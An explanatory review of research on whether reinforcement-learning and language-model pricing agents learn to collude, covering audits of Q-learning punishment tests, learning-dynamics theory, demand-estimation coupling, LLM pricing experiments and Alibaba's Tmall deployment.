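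In Den Boer and colleagues' simulations with two prices, agents did not reliably learn collusive strategies, even when the settings were changed, and many of the high prices they reached did not rest on a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning gives no immediate reason for alarm, although they expect that someone could build a better algorithm that does learn to collude. Their simulations can't show how often agents with 15 prices learn real threats to punish price cuts, but their argument about the price pattern applies to those agents too.

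The forced agent's own behaviour also complicates the test. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that agents can learn reward-and-punishment schemes that ignore the rival's actions. These schemes keep prices high through self-punishment, in which an agent that departs from its usual price goes on to charge prices that hurt itself. In the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the forced agent also returns to its old policy and often lowers its price again. Some of the cost of the cut may therefore come from the agent's own next moves, which a seller that planned the cut would be free to choose.

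### Six tests and a simple punishment rule

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso brought these objections together in an audit of 1,024 pairs of tabular agents. They trained each pair for 2 million periods in the standard market, then froze the policies and ran every test on them. The table compares the main results with what two sellers would do if both followed the rule above, charging 1.78 after equal prices and 1.473 after unequal ones. The last column is derived from that rule.

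| Test | Trained agents | Sellers who follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One seller cuts its price for one period | Rival's price falls in 99% of pairs, and both prices return in 98% | Both charge 1.473 once, then return |
| One seller raises its price for one period | Rival's price falls in 94% of pairs | Both charge 1.473 once, then return |
| Play starts from each of the 225 states | In 89% of pairs, every state leads to the same outcome | Every state leads back to 1.78 |
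| The rival is a grim trigger that starts at a high price | 77% of agents undercut it within four periods | They keep the high price, if the rival wants the same one |
| Agents swap partners with a pair that had the same price | Price gain falls to 0.138 | Nothing changes |
| One seller uses the most profitable plan against its frozen partner | Profit rises by 17.5% on average | No plan raises profit |

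The trained agents do what the rule would do in the first three tests, but not in the other three. The first three results are therefore consistent with either a real threat or an accidental pattern.

The third test explains why cuts and rises look alike. With both policies frozen, each state leads to exactly one next state. Since there are only 225 states, any sequence must eventually repeat, either at one pair of prices or in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies (89%), every starting state led to the same prices or cycle, so prices return there after any cut or rise. Calvano and colleagues reported nearly the same figure, 92%, in 2020, and saw it as evidence that agents restart cooperation even after both have departed from it.

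Training makes prices return faster and more reliably after a forced cut. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the cut on tables filled with random values, prices still returned in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, but took about 14 periods instead of five. A return is therefore good evidence that the agents have learned something only when it is quick and nearly certain.

In the fourth test, most of the trained agents undercut the grim trigger and never got back to high prices. An agent with a good sense of its opponent would not have undercut it, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But the policies were frozen, so the agents had no chance to learn what this new opponent would do. An agent used to a price of 1.78 might also trigger the punishment just by going back to 1.78 from a higher starting price. The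 result is good evidence that the agents lack a general understanding of punishment, but weaker evidence about how an agent treats the partner it trained with.

The policies look disorderly. If an agent answered its rival's prices sensibly, its price would tend to rise and fall with the best one-period reply. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when they always move together, averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The table format doesn't explain the disorder, because the researchers wrote two punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and both fitted into the same table of 225 states and worked as intended.

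### When does a cut pay?

The most important test is whether a price cut is profitable, because a threat works only if it makes cuts unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the calculation for a one-period cut, which was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the agent forced to cut its price gained 0.035 in that period and lost a discounted 0.208 in later periods. The net loss of 0.173 is about 2.7% of the value of staying at the usual price, close to the original finding.

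Then they looked for the best plan of any length. With the partner's policy frozen, an agent faces a fixed environment with 225 states, so a computer can work out the most profitable price in each state, taking the partner's reactions into account. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair had two such agents.

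A made-up example shows how a single price cut can fail while a longer plan succeeds. Both sellers start at 1.78, and the partner responds to a cut to 1.62 by charging 1.54. But the partner's table also has some odd entries. If the agent charged 1.70 and the partner 1.54 in the last period, the partner raises its price to 1.85. If the agent charged 1.66 and the partner 1.85, the partner stays at 1.85.

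| Period | Agent's price | Partner's price | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 0.219 |
| 3 and later | 1.66 | 1.85 | 0.383 |

The whole plan is worth 7.47 at δ = 0.95, about 16% more than the 6.46 from staying at 1.78. The one-period test would not detect the plan, because after the forced cut the agent would go back to its old policy, lower its price along with its partner's, and never reach the state in which the partner makes its mistake. Random exploration is also unlikely to find it, since the agent would have to charge several particular prices in a row while its partner's policy stayed the same.

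The best plan gains 17.5%, but Calvano and colleagues found a shortfall of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation changed one price at a time, only in the states of normal play, and assumed that the agent would then continue with its old policy. Such a check can't detect a plan that passes through states outside normal play. If the earlier study did compute full best replies, the two results conflict, and something in the training would have to explain the conflict.

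Training explains part of the difference. The audit used runs of fixed length and reset the market every 10,000 periods, while the original agents trained until their policies stopped changing. When the researchers trained five pairs the original way, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. This suggests that longer training closes some of the gaps in a policy, but five pairs are too few to tell how many.

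Even without a copy of its rival's policy from which to compute the best plan, a real seller may be able to find a profitable way to undercut that rival. Deng and colleagues' deep agents did so against a frozen tabular agent by trial and error, within 100,000 periods.

### New partners

If an agent has learned a general rule, such as "answer low prices with low prices", the rule should still work against an agent from another run. Calvano and colleagues tested this by rematching agents from different pairs, with learning switched on and exploration switched off. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers took the fall as a sign that coordination is almost completely specific to the pair, and the fast recovery as a sign that earlier training may still be of some use.

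If agents keep learning during a test, it is hard to tell what they had learned before it from what they learn during it. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn therefore switched learning off in a version of the market with 20 prices. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, agents from runs that differed only in the random seed went back to competitive prices on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each policy fits one opponent so closely that it fails against others.

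The audit repeated this test on a larger scale. Across 2,000 random rematches, the average price gain fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price drop from about 1.78 to 1.53. In 7% of the new pairs, the average price was below the competitive level. Agents whose old pairs had settled on the same price did no better together, so differences in the prices they had settled on can't be the cause of the drop. The agents lack a shared way of getting back to a high price from an unfamiliar state.

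Rematching alone doesn't rule out that a threat of punishment supports a pair's high prices. Two agents could have learned punishments that work between them but fail against a new partner. The calculation of the best plan is stronger evidence because it tests each agent against the partner it learned with.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also report that prices stay high when agents change partners, if each agent sees only its own last price. Such an agent can't punish a rival, because it never observes what the rival charged, so the high prices must have another cause, possibly Courthoud's self-punishment. The result may depend on the set-up, because Deng and colleagues found nearly competitive prices among tabular agents with the same restriction.

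### Beliefs that nobody tests

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute both the missed profits and the failure with unfamiliar partners to fading exploration. At first, the agents visit states all over the table, but later they rarely leave a small group around their usual prices. The other cells keep their starting values, or values based on a few visits when the partner was pricing differently.

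Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result is a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which must be right about everything it observes but can be wrong about situations that never come up. Its policy therefore need not be the best reply to what the other player would actually do, as it must be in a Nash equilibrium. In the made-up example, the agent correctly expects its partner to charge 1.78 in normal play and 1.54 after a cut. It hasn't learned that 1.70 would come next in a better plan, and it never will once exploration ends. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso present this as an interpretation and don't prove it. They say a theory by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which the two agents' estimates become correlated, may explain how such a state arises.

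If this explanation is correct, a longer price list should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. The researchers tested this with training fixed at 2 million periods. The average price gain fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With 100 or more prices, nearly all pairs ended up at the same price gain.

But the agents with long price lists may have learned very little. With 200 prices, the table has 8 million cells, so an agent that updates one cell per period can reach at most a quarter of them in 2 million periods. In the original experiment, each table starts with values that would be right against a rival that picks prices at random. The price with the highest value in such a table is about 1.58, a price gain of 0.24. If the audit used the same starting values, its agents with 100 or 200 prices were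 still charging roughly the price that had the highest value before any training. Calvano and colleagues let agents with 100 prices run until their policies stabilized and found an average profit gain of 70%.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

*Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) responds to earlier criticism. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices among Q-learning agents that couldn't collude, because they had no memory or cared only about the current period. The paper calls this *spurious* collusion, in which agents keep prices high because they miss a chance to earn more. In *genuine* collusion, agents keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation.

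The reply argues that the way agents explore determines which kind appears. Its market has two identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who will pay up to 2, so the competitive price is at or just above cost. One group of agents explored at random, less and less often. The other group never explored at random, but tried different prices because their starting values were optimistic, a method called *optimistic initialisation*.

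Without memory, the agents that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost on their list. Those with optimistic starting values settled at far higher prices. The same happened when agents had memory but a discount factor close to 0. A plausible reason is that an optimistic agent stops trying other prices once its estimates have fallen to what it earns. If it last tried a low price when its rival's price was also low, it may keep rating that price as poor because it has no reason to try it again.

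Patient agents that had a memory and explored at random earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. A forced price cut set off a price war between them, but not between optimistic agents that had no memory or a discount factor near 0. In their reply, Calvano and colleagues therefore treat the patient agents' high prices as genuine collusion. They accept Epivent and Lambin's finding that agents also punish price rises, and note that a grim trigger does the same, but they find it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error.

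The reply, published three years before the audit, relies on a forced one-period price cut to identify punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that agents can pass this test even when a better plan is available to them. Using the reply's terms, they call deterrence incomplete, meaning that it is genuine for a one-period cut but spurious for the best plan, because the agents don't recognise what they could gain from it.

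But the audit doesn't explain the role of patience. If high prices came only from the accidental shape of two frozen policies, it isn't obvious why they should fall when agents care less about the future. The audit tested only one discount factor, 0.95, so its results can't resolve this. The findings fit together best if the agents do learn that an ordinary price cut leads to a period of low profit, which keeps them from cutting. Their policies are too poorly trained in other situations to stop a rival that plans several steps ahead. The high prices may last only until such a rival appears, and whether they count as collusion depends on the definition.

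### The same tests on deep agents

A neural network might learn more orderly punishments than a table, because what it learns about one price also affects its response to similar prices, though this could also blur the punishments. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that high prices among deep agents may simply be failures to optimise, caused by too little time, too little data or the complexity of the problem. Unstable networks and random draws from a replay buffer can also produce prices that look coordinated. Pai and colleagues would call an outcome collusion only if the agents' policies react to past prices in a way that makes price cuts unprofitable.

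Friedrich and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test on deep Q-networks in their market with limited stock and a 20-period season. They made one agent cut its price in period 1 or period 9. The rival reacted only slightly, and the deviating agent soon returned to almost its usual price. Over the season, the deviating agent's profit was unchanged and its rival's fell by 0.2%, which suggests that any threat of punishment for price cuts was weak at best.

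They also mapped how the agents respond to different combinations of prices, averaged over 100 pairs. When the opponent cut its price, the average agent charged less than the previous price. Near the start and end of the season, it also lowered its price further after cutting it itself, as if it expected a price war. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the agents understand competitive pricing and choose to collude using rewards and punishments. The map is consistent with that, but an average over many pairs can show a pattern that few individual pairs follow. When Calvano and colleagues averaged the policies of their tabular agents, the differences between pairs cancelled out, and the average response barely changed with the prices.

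Frick tested individual agents with price cuts that lasted one or five periods. Only 36% of the cuts were unprofitable, compared with over 90% for tabular agents. His agents' prices were also lower before the cut. Neither Frick nor Friedrich and colleagues computed the best plan against a partner whose strategy was held fixed, so even the agents that passed Frick's test might lose to a more patient opponent.

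That calculation would be no harder for some deep agents than for tabular ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso caution that their argument about repeating states does not carry over to neural networks. This is true for agents such as Frick's, which can charge any price within a range. But Hettich's deep Q-networks take only the last two prices as input and choose from 15 possible prices. Once frozen, such a network is equivalent to a table of 225 states with one price for each, so a computer could find the best plan against it exactly.

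If an agent can choose from a continuous range of prices, researchers could freeze it and train a new agent against it. If the new agent learns to earn more than the frozen agent's original partner did, no effective threat protects the high price. If it doesn't, the high price may be protected, or the new agent may not have searched well enough.

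## Can anyone predict what a group of learning agents will do?

Predicting what agents will do before they train is harder than testing their frozen policies afterwards, for three reasons. First, a repeated pricing game has many equilibria, as the folk theorem shows, so even agents that are certain to reach one could end up at very different prices. Second, agents that all learn at once may never reach an equilibrium. Third, a small change in the set-up, such as how long the sellers keep experimenting, can move prices from the competitive level almost to the monopoly level. The evidence on all three comes from proofs about simplified learners and from simulations, one of which uses demand estimates from the Boston rental market.

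### Two learners that never settle

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time, so any difficulty in predicting play doesn't come from having several equilibria.

Suppose the first player shows heads with probability x and the second with probability y. The first player wins (2x − 1)(2y − 1) on average, and the second loses the same amount. Both use *gradient ascent*, which means that they move their own probability in the direction that raises their own winnings, in proportion to the slope. With a step size of 0.1, they make these changes at the same moment:

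new x = x + 0.4 × (y − 0.5)

new y = y − 0.4 × (x − 0.5)

If the first player starts with slightly too many heads, the first four steps look like this:

| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.420 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.386 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.366 | 0.135 |

Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 0.4², or 1.16, so the distance grows by about 7.7%. On the 24th step x would fall below zero, so the program has to hold it at zero. After that, the players keep circling near the edges. A step size of 0.01 slows the growth to 0.08% per step but does not reverse it.

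The players take about 16 steps to complete a circle, and during the first one each shows heads about half the time. Their average behaviour therefore looks like the equilibrium even as their play moves away from it. Many guarantees in learning theory are about such averages. A learner has *no regret* if, in the long run, it earns at least as much per round as the best single action would have earned. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that the round-by-round play of such learners can cycle, diverge or be chaotic even though the guarantee holds.

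The guarantee may not narrow down the average much either. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* examines which outcomes are consistent with the guarantee in two small pricing markets. With linear demand, all of these outcomes are near the competitive price, but when the cheapest seller takes every customer, they include prices that no seller should ever charge.

### A market where learning does settle

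Gradient ascent works much better in the standard test market. Suppose two sellers without memory each adjust their price in proportion to the slope of their own profit:

slope = q × (1 − (p − 1)(1 − q) / 0.25)

where p is the seller's price and q its share of potential buyers. If both start at the monopoly price of 1.925, the slope is −0.49, so with a step size of 0.1 both cut their price to about 1.88. They reach about 1.61 after 10 steps, 1.52 after 20 and 1.48 after 40. Close to the competitive price of 1.473, the remaining gap shrinks by about 11% per step.

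The difference comes from how the players respond to each other. In matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so whenever one adjusts, the other has a reason to adjust too. In the logit market, a rival's price cut of 0.10 lowers a seller's own best price by only about 0.04, so each reaction is smaller than the one before.

This calculation covers two identical sellers and one starting point. Bichler and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that gradient methods are known to converge in "strictly monotone" games, but that few games qualify and little is known about which price-setting markets guarantee convergence. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand* (Guo and Ying, 2023) proves convergence in a related market, where customers compare each price with a reference price that depends on past prices. Two firms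 that follow the slope of their log-revenue, in steps that shrink over time, reach the market's only stationary equilibrium.

Real sellers rarely know the slope of their profit curve, and they see only the profit from the price they charged. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* gives a proof for some learners in this position. A *mean-based* learner compares prices by the average profit each would have earned given its rivals' past prices. It charges a price less and less often if another price has a clearly higher average. A mean-based version of Exp3, a widely used method, estimates these averages from its own profits alone.

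The standard test market shows why such learners end up near the competitive price. If neither seller can charge more than 1.925, any price above 1.66 earns less than 1.66 does, whatever the rival charges. Mean-based learners therefore drop those prices. Once neither seller charges more than 1.66, they drop prices above 1.55 for the same reason, then prices above 1.51, and so on. They also drop low prices this way, starting with the lowest. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that in symmetric markets with a fixed price list, mean-based learners almost surely end up at or close to the competitive price. The result holds for logit demand, linear demand and markets where the cheapest seller makes every sale, even if sellers use different mean-based methods and enter at different times. But the proof doesn't show how long learners take to reach that price, and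 the mean-based version of Exp3 is slow.

The same paper simulates four faster methods that the proof doesn't cover, with 21 prices, 250,000 periods and ten seeds. Prices ended near the competitive level in nearly every pairing of two sellers. The exception was when both sellers used upper confidence bound learning, which often led to high prices, but the results varied so much between runs that the researchers call them unpredictable.

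These learners don't see their rival's last price, so they can't make a high price depend on the rival's behaviour. When agents do see past prices, each chooses a policy instead of a single price, and the argument that rules out high prices one by one no longer applies.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Pricing agents use uncoupled rules, since a seller doesn't know its rivals' profits. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that if an uncoupled rule is deterministic, runs in continuous time and depends only on the players' current strategies, it fails to reach equilibrium in some games, including some with only one equilibrium.

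Random choices can help. Milionis and colleagues note that an uncoupled rule with randomness, from a 2006 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, can come close to equilibrium almost certainly. The 2006 paper also shows, as *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) restates, that no simple rule always leads play to a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in every ordinary game that has one. But the 2023 paper proves that when there are many players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of those games.

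Convergence can also take too long to be useful. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with two actions per player, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule may need just to get near an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players.

Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled and consider any continuous rule that turns the players' current probabilities into the next ones, without randomness or memory. They conclude that in a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides, every such rule has some starting points that don't lead to an equilibrium. For a range of similar games, they prove that no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

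Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier theorem, narrow this claim in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that a rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium does converge in every game, from every starting point. The earlier theorem holds only under a stricter definition of convergence, and it relies on a *degenerate* game, meaning one with numerical coincidences that almost no game has.

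The rule that moves players straight toward an equilibrium is impractical because they would have to find the equilibrium first, and no efficient method for that is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with efficiently computable steps converges in every game, unless a widely held assumption of computer science is wrong.

Even a fully known, deterministic learning process can be unpredictable. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two reinforcement learners that play rock-paper-scissors. When one player's gain is the other's loss, learning follows a regular path from some starting points and a chaotic one from others. On a chaotic path, small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. If a difference doubles every 10 rounds, an error of one millionth grows to one thousandth after 100 rounds and covers the whole range of probabilities after 200. Milionis and colleagues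 cite simulations suggesting that chaos is typical when players learn in more general games.

Each of these results shows either that every rule of a given type fails in some game, or that one learning process is chaotic in one game. None is about pricing, so they don't show that pricing agents will fail to settle, and several methods succeed in the logit market without memory. Deep pricing agents also break some of the theorems' assumptions, because they choose prices at random and learn from stored experience. But the theorems do mean that a forecaster can't assume agents will reach an equilibrium just because they keep learning.

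### How sellers' estimates become linked

Some theories do predict high prices without assuming that agents threaten to punish each other. One, by Banchio and Mantegazza, is based on *coupling*, in which two agents' estimates can start to move together because both agents learn from the same series of events.

For example, suppose two sellers in the standard market can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. They have no memory and take only current profit into account. Each keeps an estimate of the profit from each price. After every period, it moves the estimate for the price it charged 10% of the way towards the profit it earned. At first, both sellers' estimates are 0.31 for the low price and 0.30 for the high one.

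Both sellers charge the low price and earn 0.223, so their estimates for it fall to 0.301 and then to 0.293. The high price now looks better to both, so they switch to it in the same period. Each earns 0.337, which raises their estimates for the high price, so they keep charging it.

A seller that charged 1.473 while its rival stayed at 1.925 would earn 0.368. But one random try raises its estimate of the profit from the low price only from 0.293 to 0.301. Once its estimate for the high price is close to 0.337, the seller needs about nine such tries before it prefers the low price. If it then switches, its rival's profit drops to 0.118, and the rival soon cuts its price too. Both earn 0.223 again, their estimates for the low price fall, and they can return to the high one.

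*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) summarises the original result. In a two-action prisoner's dilemma, coupling can sustain collusive outcomes if learning is slow enough, but it can disappear at other learning rates. In the example, the coupling would also disappear if the sellers calculated what every price would have earned in each period, because they would see the 0.368 immediately.

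Two copies of the same deterministic algorithm can be linked even more closely. Baek and colleagues describe a study by Hansen and colleagues of two upper confidence bound learners in a market without noise. After two rounds the learners have identical estimates, and from the third round on they always charge the same price, so neither ever has data on what it would earn by undercutting the other. This helps explain why the method produced high prices only against itself in the simulations above.

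### Sellers that leave rivals out of their demand estimates

A seller may fit a demand curve to its own past prices and sales and ignore its rivals. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such a seller *oblivious*. In their main example, two sellers have no costs, and each seller's sales are, apart from random noise,

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

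The competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price about 2.08. An oblivious seller estimates how many sales it loses when it raises its price. The true answer is 1 unit for each increase of 1, but the seller underestimates it if the rival's price tends to rise at the same time. Suppose the rival's price moves by r on average when the seller's own price moves by 1. The seller then estimates a loss of 1 − 0.4r. Two identical sellers that both make this error settle where

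price = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

| Rival's average move, r | Estimated loss of sales | Price where both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.08 |

If the two prices always move together, the sellers charge the full monopoly price, even though each tries to maximise only its own profit. Predicting the price therefore requires predicting how strongly the two price histories will be correlated.

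Baek and colleagues show that the correlation can arise by itself. In their model, sellers first charge random prices independently of one another, then always charge the best price according to their fitted demand curves. In Wu and Zeevi's example, if both sellers start with prices around 1.2, the best price on each curve is higher than that. The two prices rise together, so each seller loses few customers, and the best price on each curve rises further.

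Baek and colleagues calculate where prices end up when sellers start from the same average price, the initial variation is very small, and the market runs for a very long time. If the starting price is below the competitive level or above the monopoly level, prices converge to the monopoly price. If it is between those levels, prices stay where they started. In Wu and Zeevi's market, sellers that start around 1.2 or 2.3 would therefore end at 2.08, while sellers that start around 1.8 would stay there. When two sellers start from different average prices, at least a quarter of all combinations of starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level.

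Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment pricing using demand estimates for the Greater Boston area, and prices again rose above the benchmark. The effect was strongest when landlords first tried similar rents on the same side of the benchmark. The researchers calibrated costs so that observed rents would count as competitive, so the simulation can't show whether actual rents are too high.

Wu and Zeevi reach a more reassuring conclusion about sellers that experiment by adding small random changes to their prices. If the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level, because independent experiments remove the correlation. But if the experiments shrink quickly enough, the outcome depends on chance. Three simulated runs with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price, and at no clear level.

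The two papers differ mainly in whether sellers keep experimenting. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that other models, in which sellers continue to experiment independently, lead to competitive prices. But *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) finds that if sellers' experiments are correlated, for example because they test price increases at the same time, oblivious sellers settle away from the competitive price even if they never stop experimenting. Sellers that include all their rivals' prices in the estimate still reach the competitive price.

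Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers should want to include rivals' prices in their models. In a mixed market, sellers that do this earn more than oblivious sellers, which ignore those prices. If each seller can choose, the only equilibrium is for all of them to include rivals' prices. So a market of oblivious sellers is unlikely to last if rivals' prices are easy to observe. But Baek and colleagues point out that many firms can't see those prices in real time or prefer a simpler model.

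### Why the proofs stop short of deep networks

All of these proofs replace a noisy learning process with a simpler one. If each update is small, the random errors largely cancel out, and a differential equation can describe the average movement. Researchers then look for points where the movement stops and check whether small disturbances from those points die out. Baek and colleagues need to track only the averages and correlations of the sellers' prices. The coupling example has four estimates in total.

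Possnig applied this approach to actor-critic learners that respond to past events, and showed that some of them converge to collusion. Cartea and colleagues derived similar equations for other algorithms that react to a state. This work comes closest to deep pricing agents, but Frick explains why Possnig's results don't cover his own:

- Possnig's agents maximise discounted profit, an objective that Frick rejects for agents that use networks.
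- The proofs don't extend to policies that choose prices at random.
- They also don't extend to *overparameterised* networks, which have far more weights than the task requires.

Many different settings of the weights in an overparameterised network produce the same prices, so the weights may keep drifting after the policy has settled. Where they drift can change the side effects of the next update. A theory that tracks only prices leaves out this drift, but tracking every weight takes over a million equations for each of Frick's actors. The next update also depends on which old records the agent happens to draw from its replay buffer.

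Frick concludes that there is no general guarantee that a reinforcement learner in this market, whether it uses a table or a network, will reach an equilibrium or even a stable, useful policy. Deep learning can be unpredictable even when an agent has no rival. He cites work by Henderson and colleagues on single agents that control simulated machines, in which about two-thirds of training runs failed to learn a sensible policy.

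### Surprises in other games

Researchers have seen similar problems in games unrelated to pricing. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then began to lock the ramps away before the game started.

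Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The designers had written the rules, the reward and the physics, but they had not known this was possible and could not list the strategies in advance. Each new strategy worked only because of what the other team had just learned, so studying one team alone would not have revealed it.

Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind measured how closely agents adapt to their training partners. Their 2017 method, *joint policy correlation*, trains the same pair of players several times with different seeds. It then matches each first player with the second players from all the runs. The loss is

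(average score with own partner − average score with other partners) / average score with own partner

In three versions of a laser tag game, the loss ranged from about a third to nearly three-quarters, but it was close to zero in a game where players gather apples. By a similar calculation, the tabular pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched lost 80% of their average price gain. A forecast for one pair of trained agents may therefore not hold for another pair, even if all four agents learned in the same way.

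### When four language models set prices

Language models don't have to learn a market from scratch, so their prices might be easier to predict. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested inexpensive models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. They set prices in a logit market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee gave each model the history of the last 20 periods and its own short notes, and told it to maximise long-run profit. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 periods per run.

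When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT figure was negative because the sellers' average price, 2.62, was so high that too few customers bought anything, not because the sellers were competing.

The model doesn't determine the result of a single run, although Lee calls collusion a property of the model. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive level and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2. In 4 of the 20 Gemini markets, all sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and each earned less than half of the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

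A simple way to forecast a mixed market is to average the results for the models in it. The table compares this forecast with what happened. In markets with two models, each model ran two of the four sellers.

| Models in the market | Forecast profit gain | Actual profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
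| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The forecast is off by 0.22 on average. Lee attributes the pattern to opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both nearly stopped adjusting their prices after about 30 periods, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price.

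That explanation came after the results, and chance may account for part of the differences. None of the seven differences remains statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the difference for all four models remains significant in a second test. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, with identical settings. Markets with Gemini and GPT earned 0.30 less than the forecast in the first batch and 0.43 more in the second.

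It was much easier to predict whether prices would settle. They settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of 100 runs with it. Lee also reports a consistent earnings ranking when two models share a market: DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four compete, but in the paper's figures Claude earns slightly more than DeepSeek there.

These results come from one prompt and one simulated market, and providers replace their models every few months. Lee expects the specific ranking to change.

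### Forecasting from early prices

Early prices may predict the outcome even when the set-up doesn't. Lee compared each run's profit gain in periods 51 to 100 with its gain in periods 151 to 200. In markets with only Claude, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the runs most profitable early on were almost always the most profitable later. In markets with only GPT, it was 0.96, even though prices never settled. The correlation was lowest, at 0.54, in markets with both Gemini and GPT.

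Two runs with the same settings can end with very different results, but an observer can often tell after 100 of the 200 periods which run will be more profitable.

Such early forecasts may not be possible for deep reinforcement learning agents. Frick's agents still looked competitive after 10,000 periods, which is more than a year if they set prices once an hour, and raised their prices only later.

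## Do such agents set real prices today?

Deep reinforcement learning agents have set real prices in at least one documented case. In experiments that began in July 2018 and lasted for months, Alibaba let them price thousands of products on Tmall, the largest online store for brands in China. It is unclear how many sellers use such agents in 2026, partly because, as Deng and colleagues point out, firms keep the details of their pricing programs secret so that nobody can exploit the programs. Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that field uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few have adequate documentation.

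Evidence that a company lets a learning program set its prices varies in strength. A technical account that describes the program's inputs, learning method and results is the most convincing. A vendor's statement that its software learns is much weaker, because it could refer to anything from a simple demand estimate to a deep network. Sometimes researchers have only price records and infer from them that a seller has started to use some kind of program. These records can be good evidence of what happened to prices, but they don't show which method the program uses.

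### The Alibaba experiments

*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), written by five Alibaba employees, gives the technical account of the Tmall experiments. The agents set one price per product per day. An agent generally had to stay between the product's lowest and highest prices over a set past period, which kept it from trying extreme prices. It observed the product's price and discounts, its sales, its visitors, and the comments and data on similar products, which is much more than agents in most simulations observe. The researchers based its reward on revenue or profit per visitor instead of total revenue, because swings in the number of visitors can hide the effect of a price.

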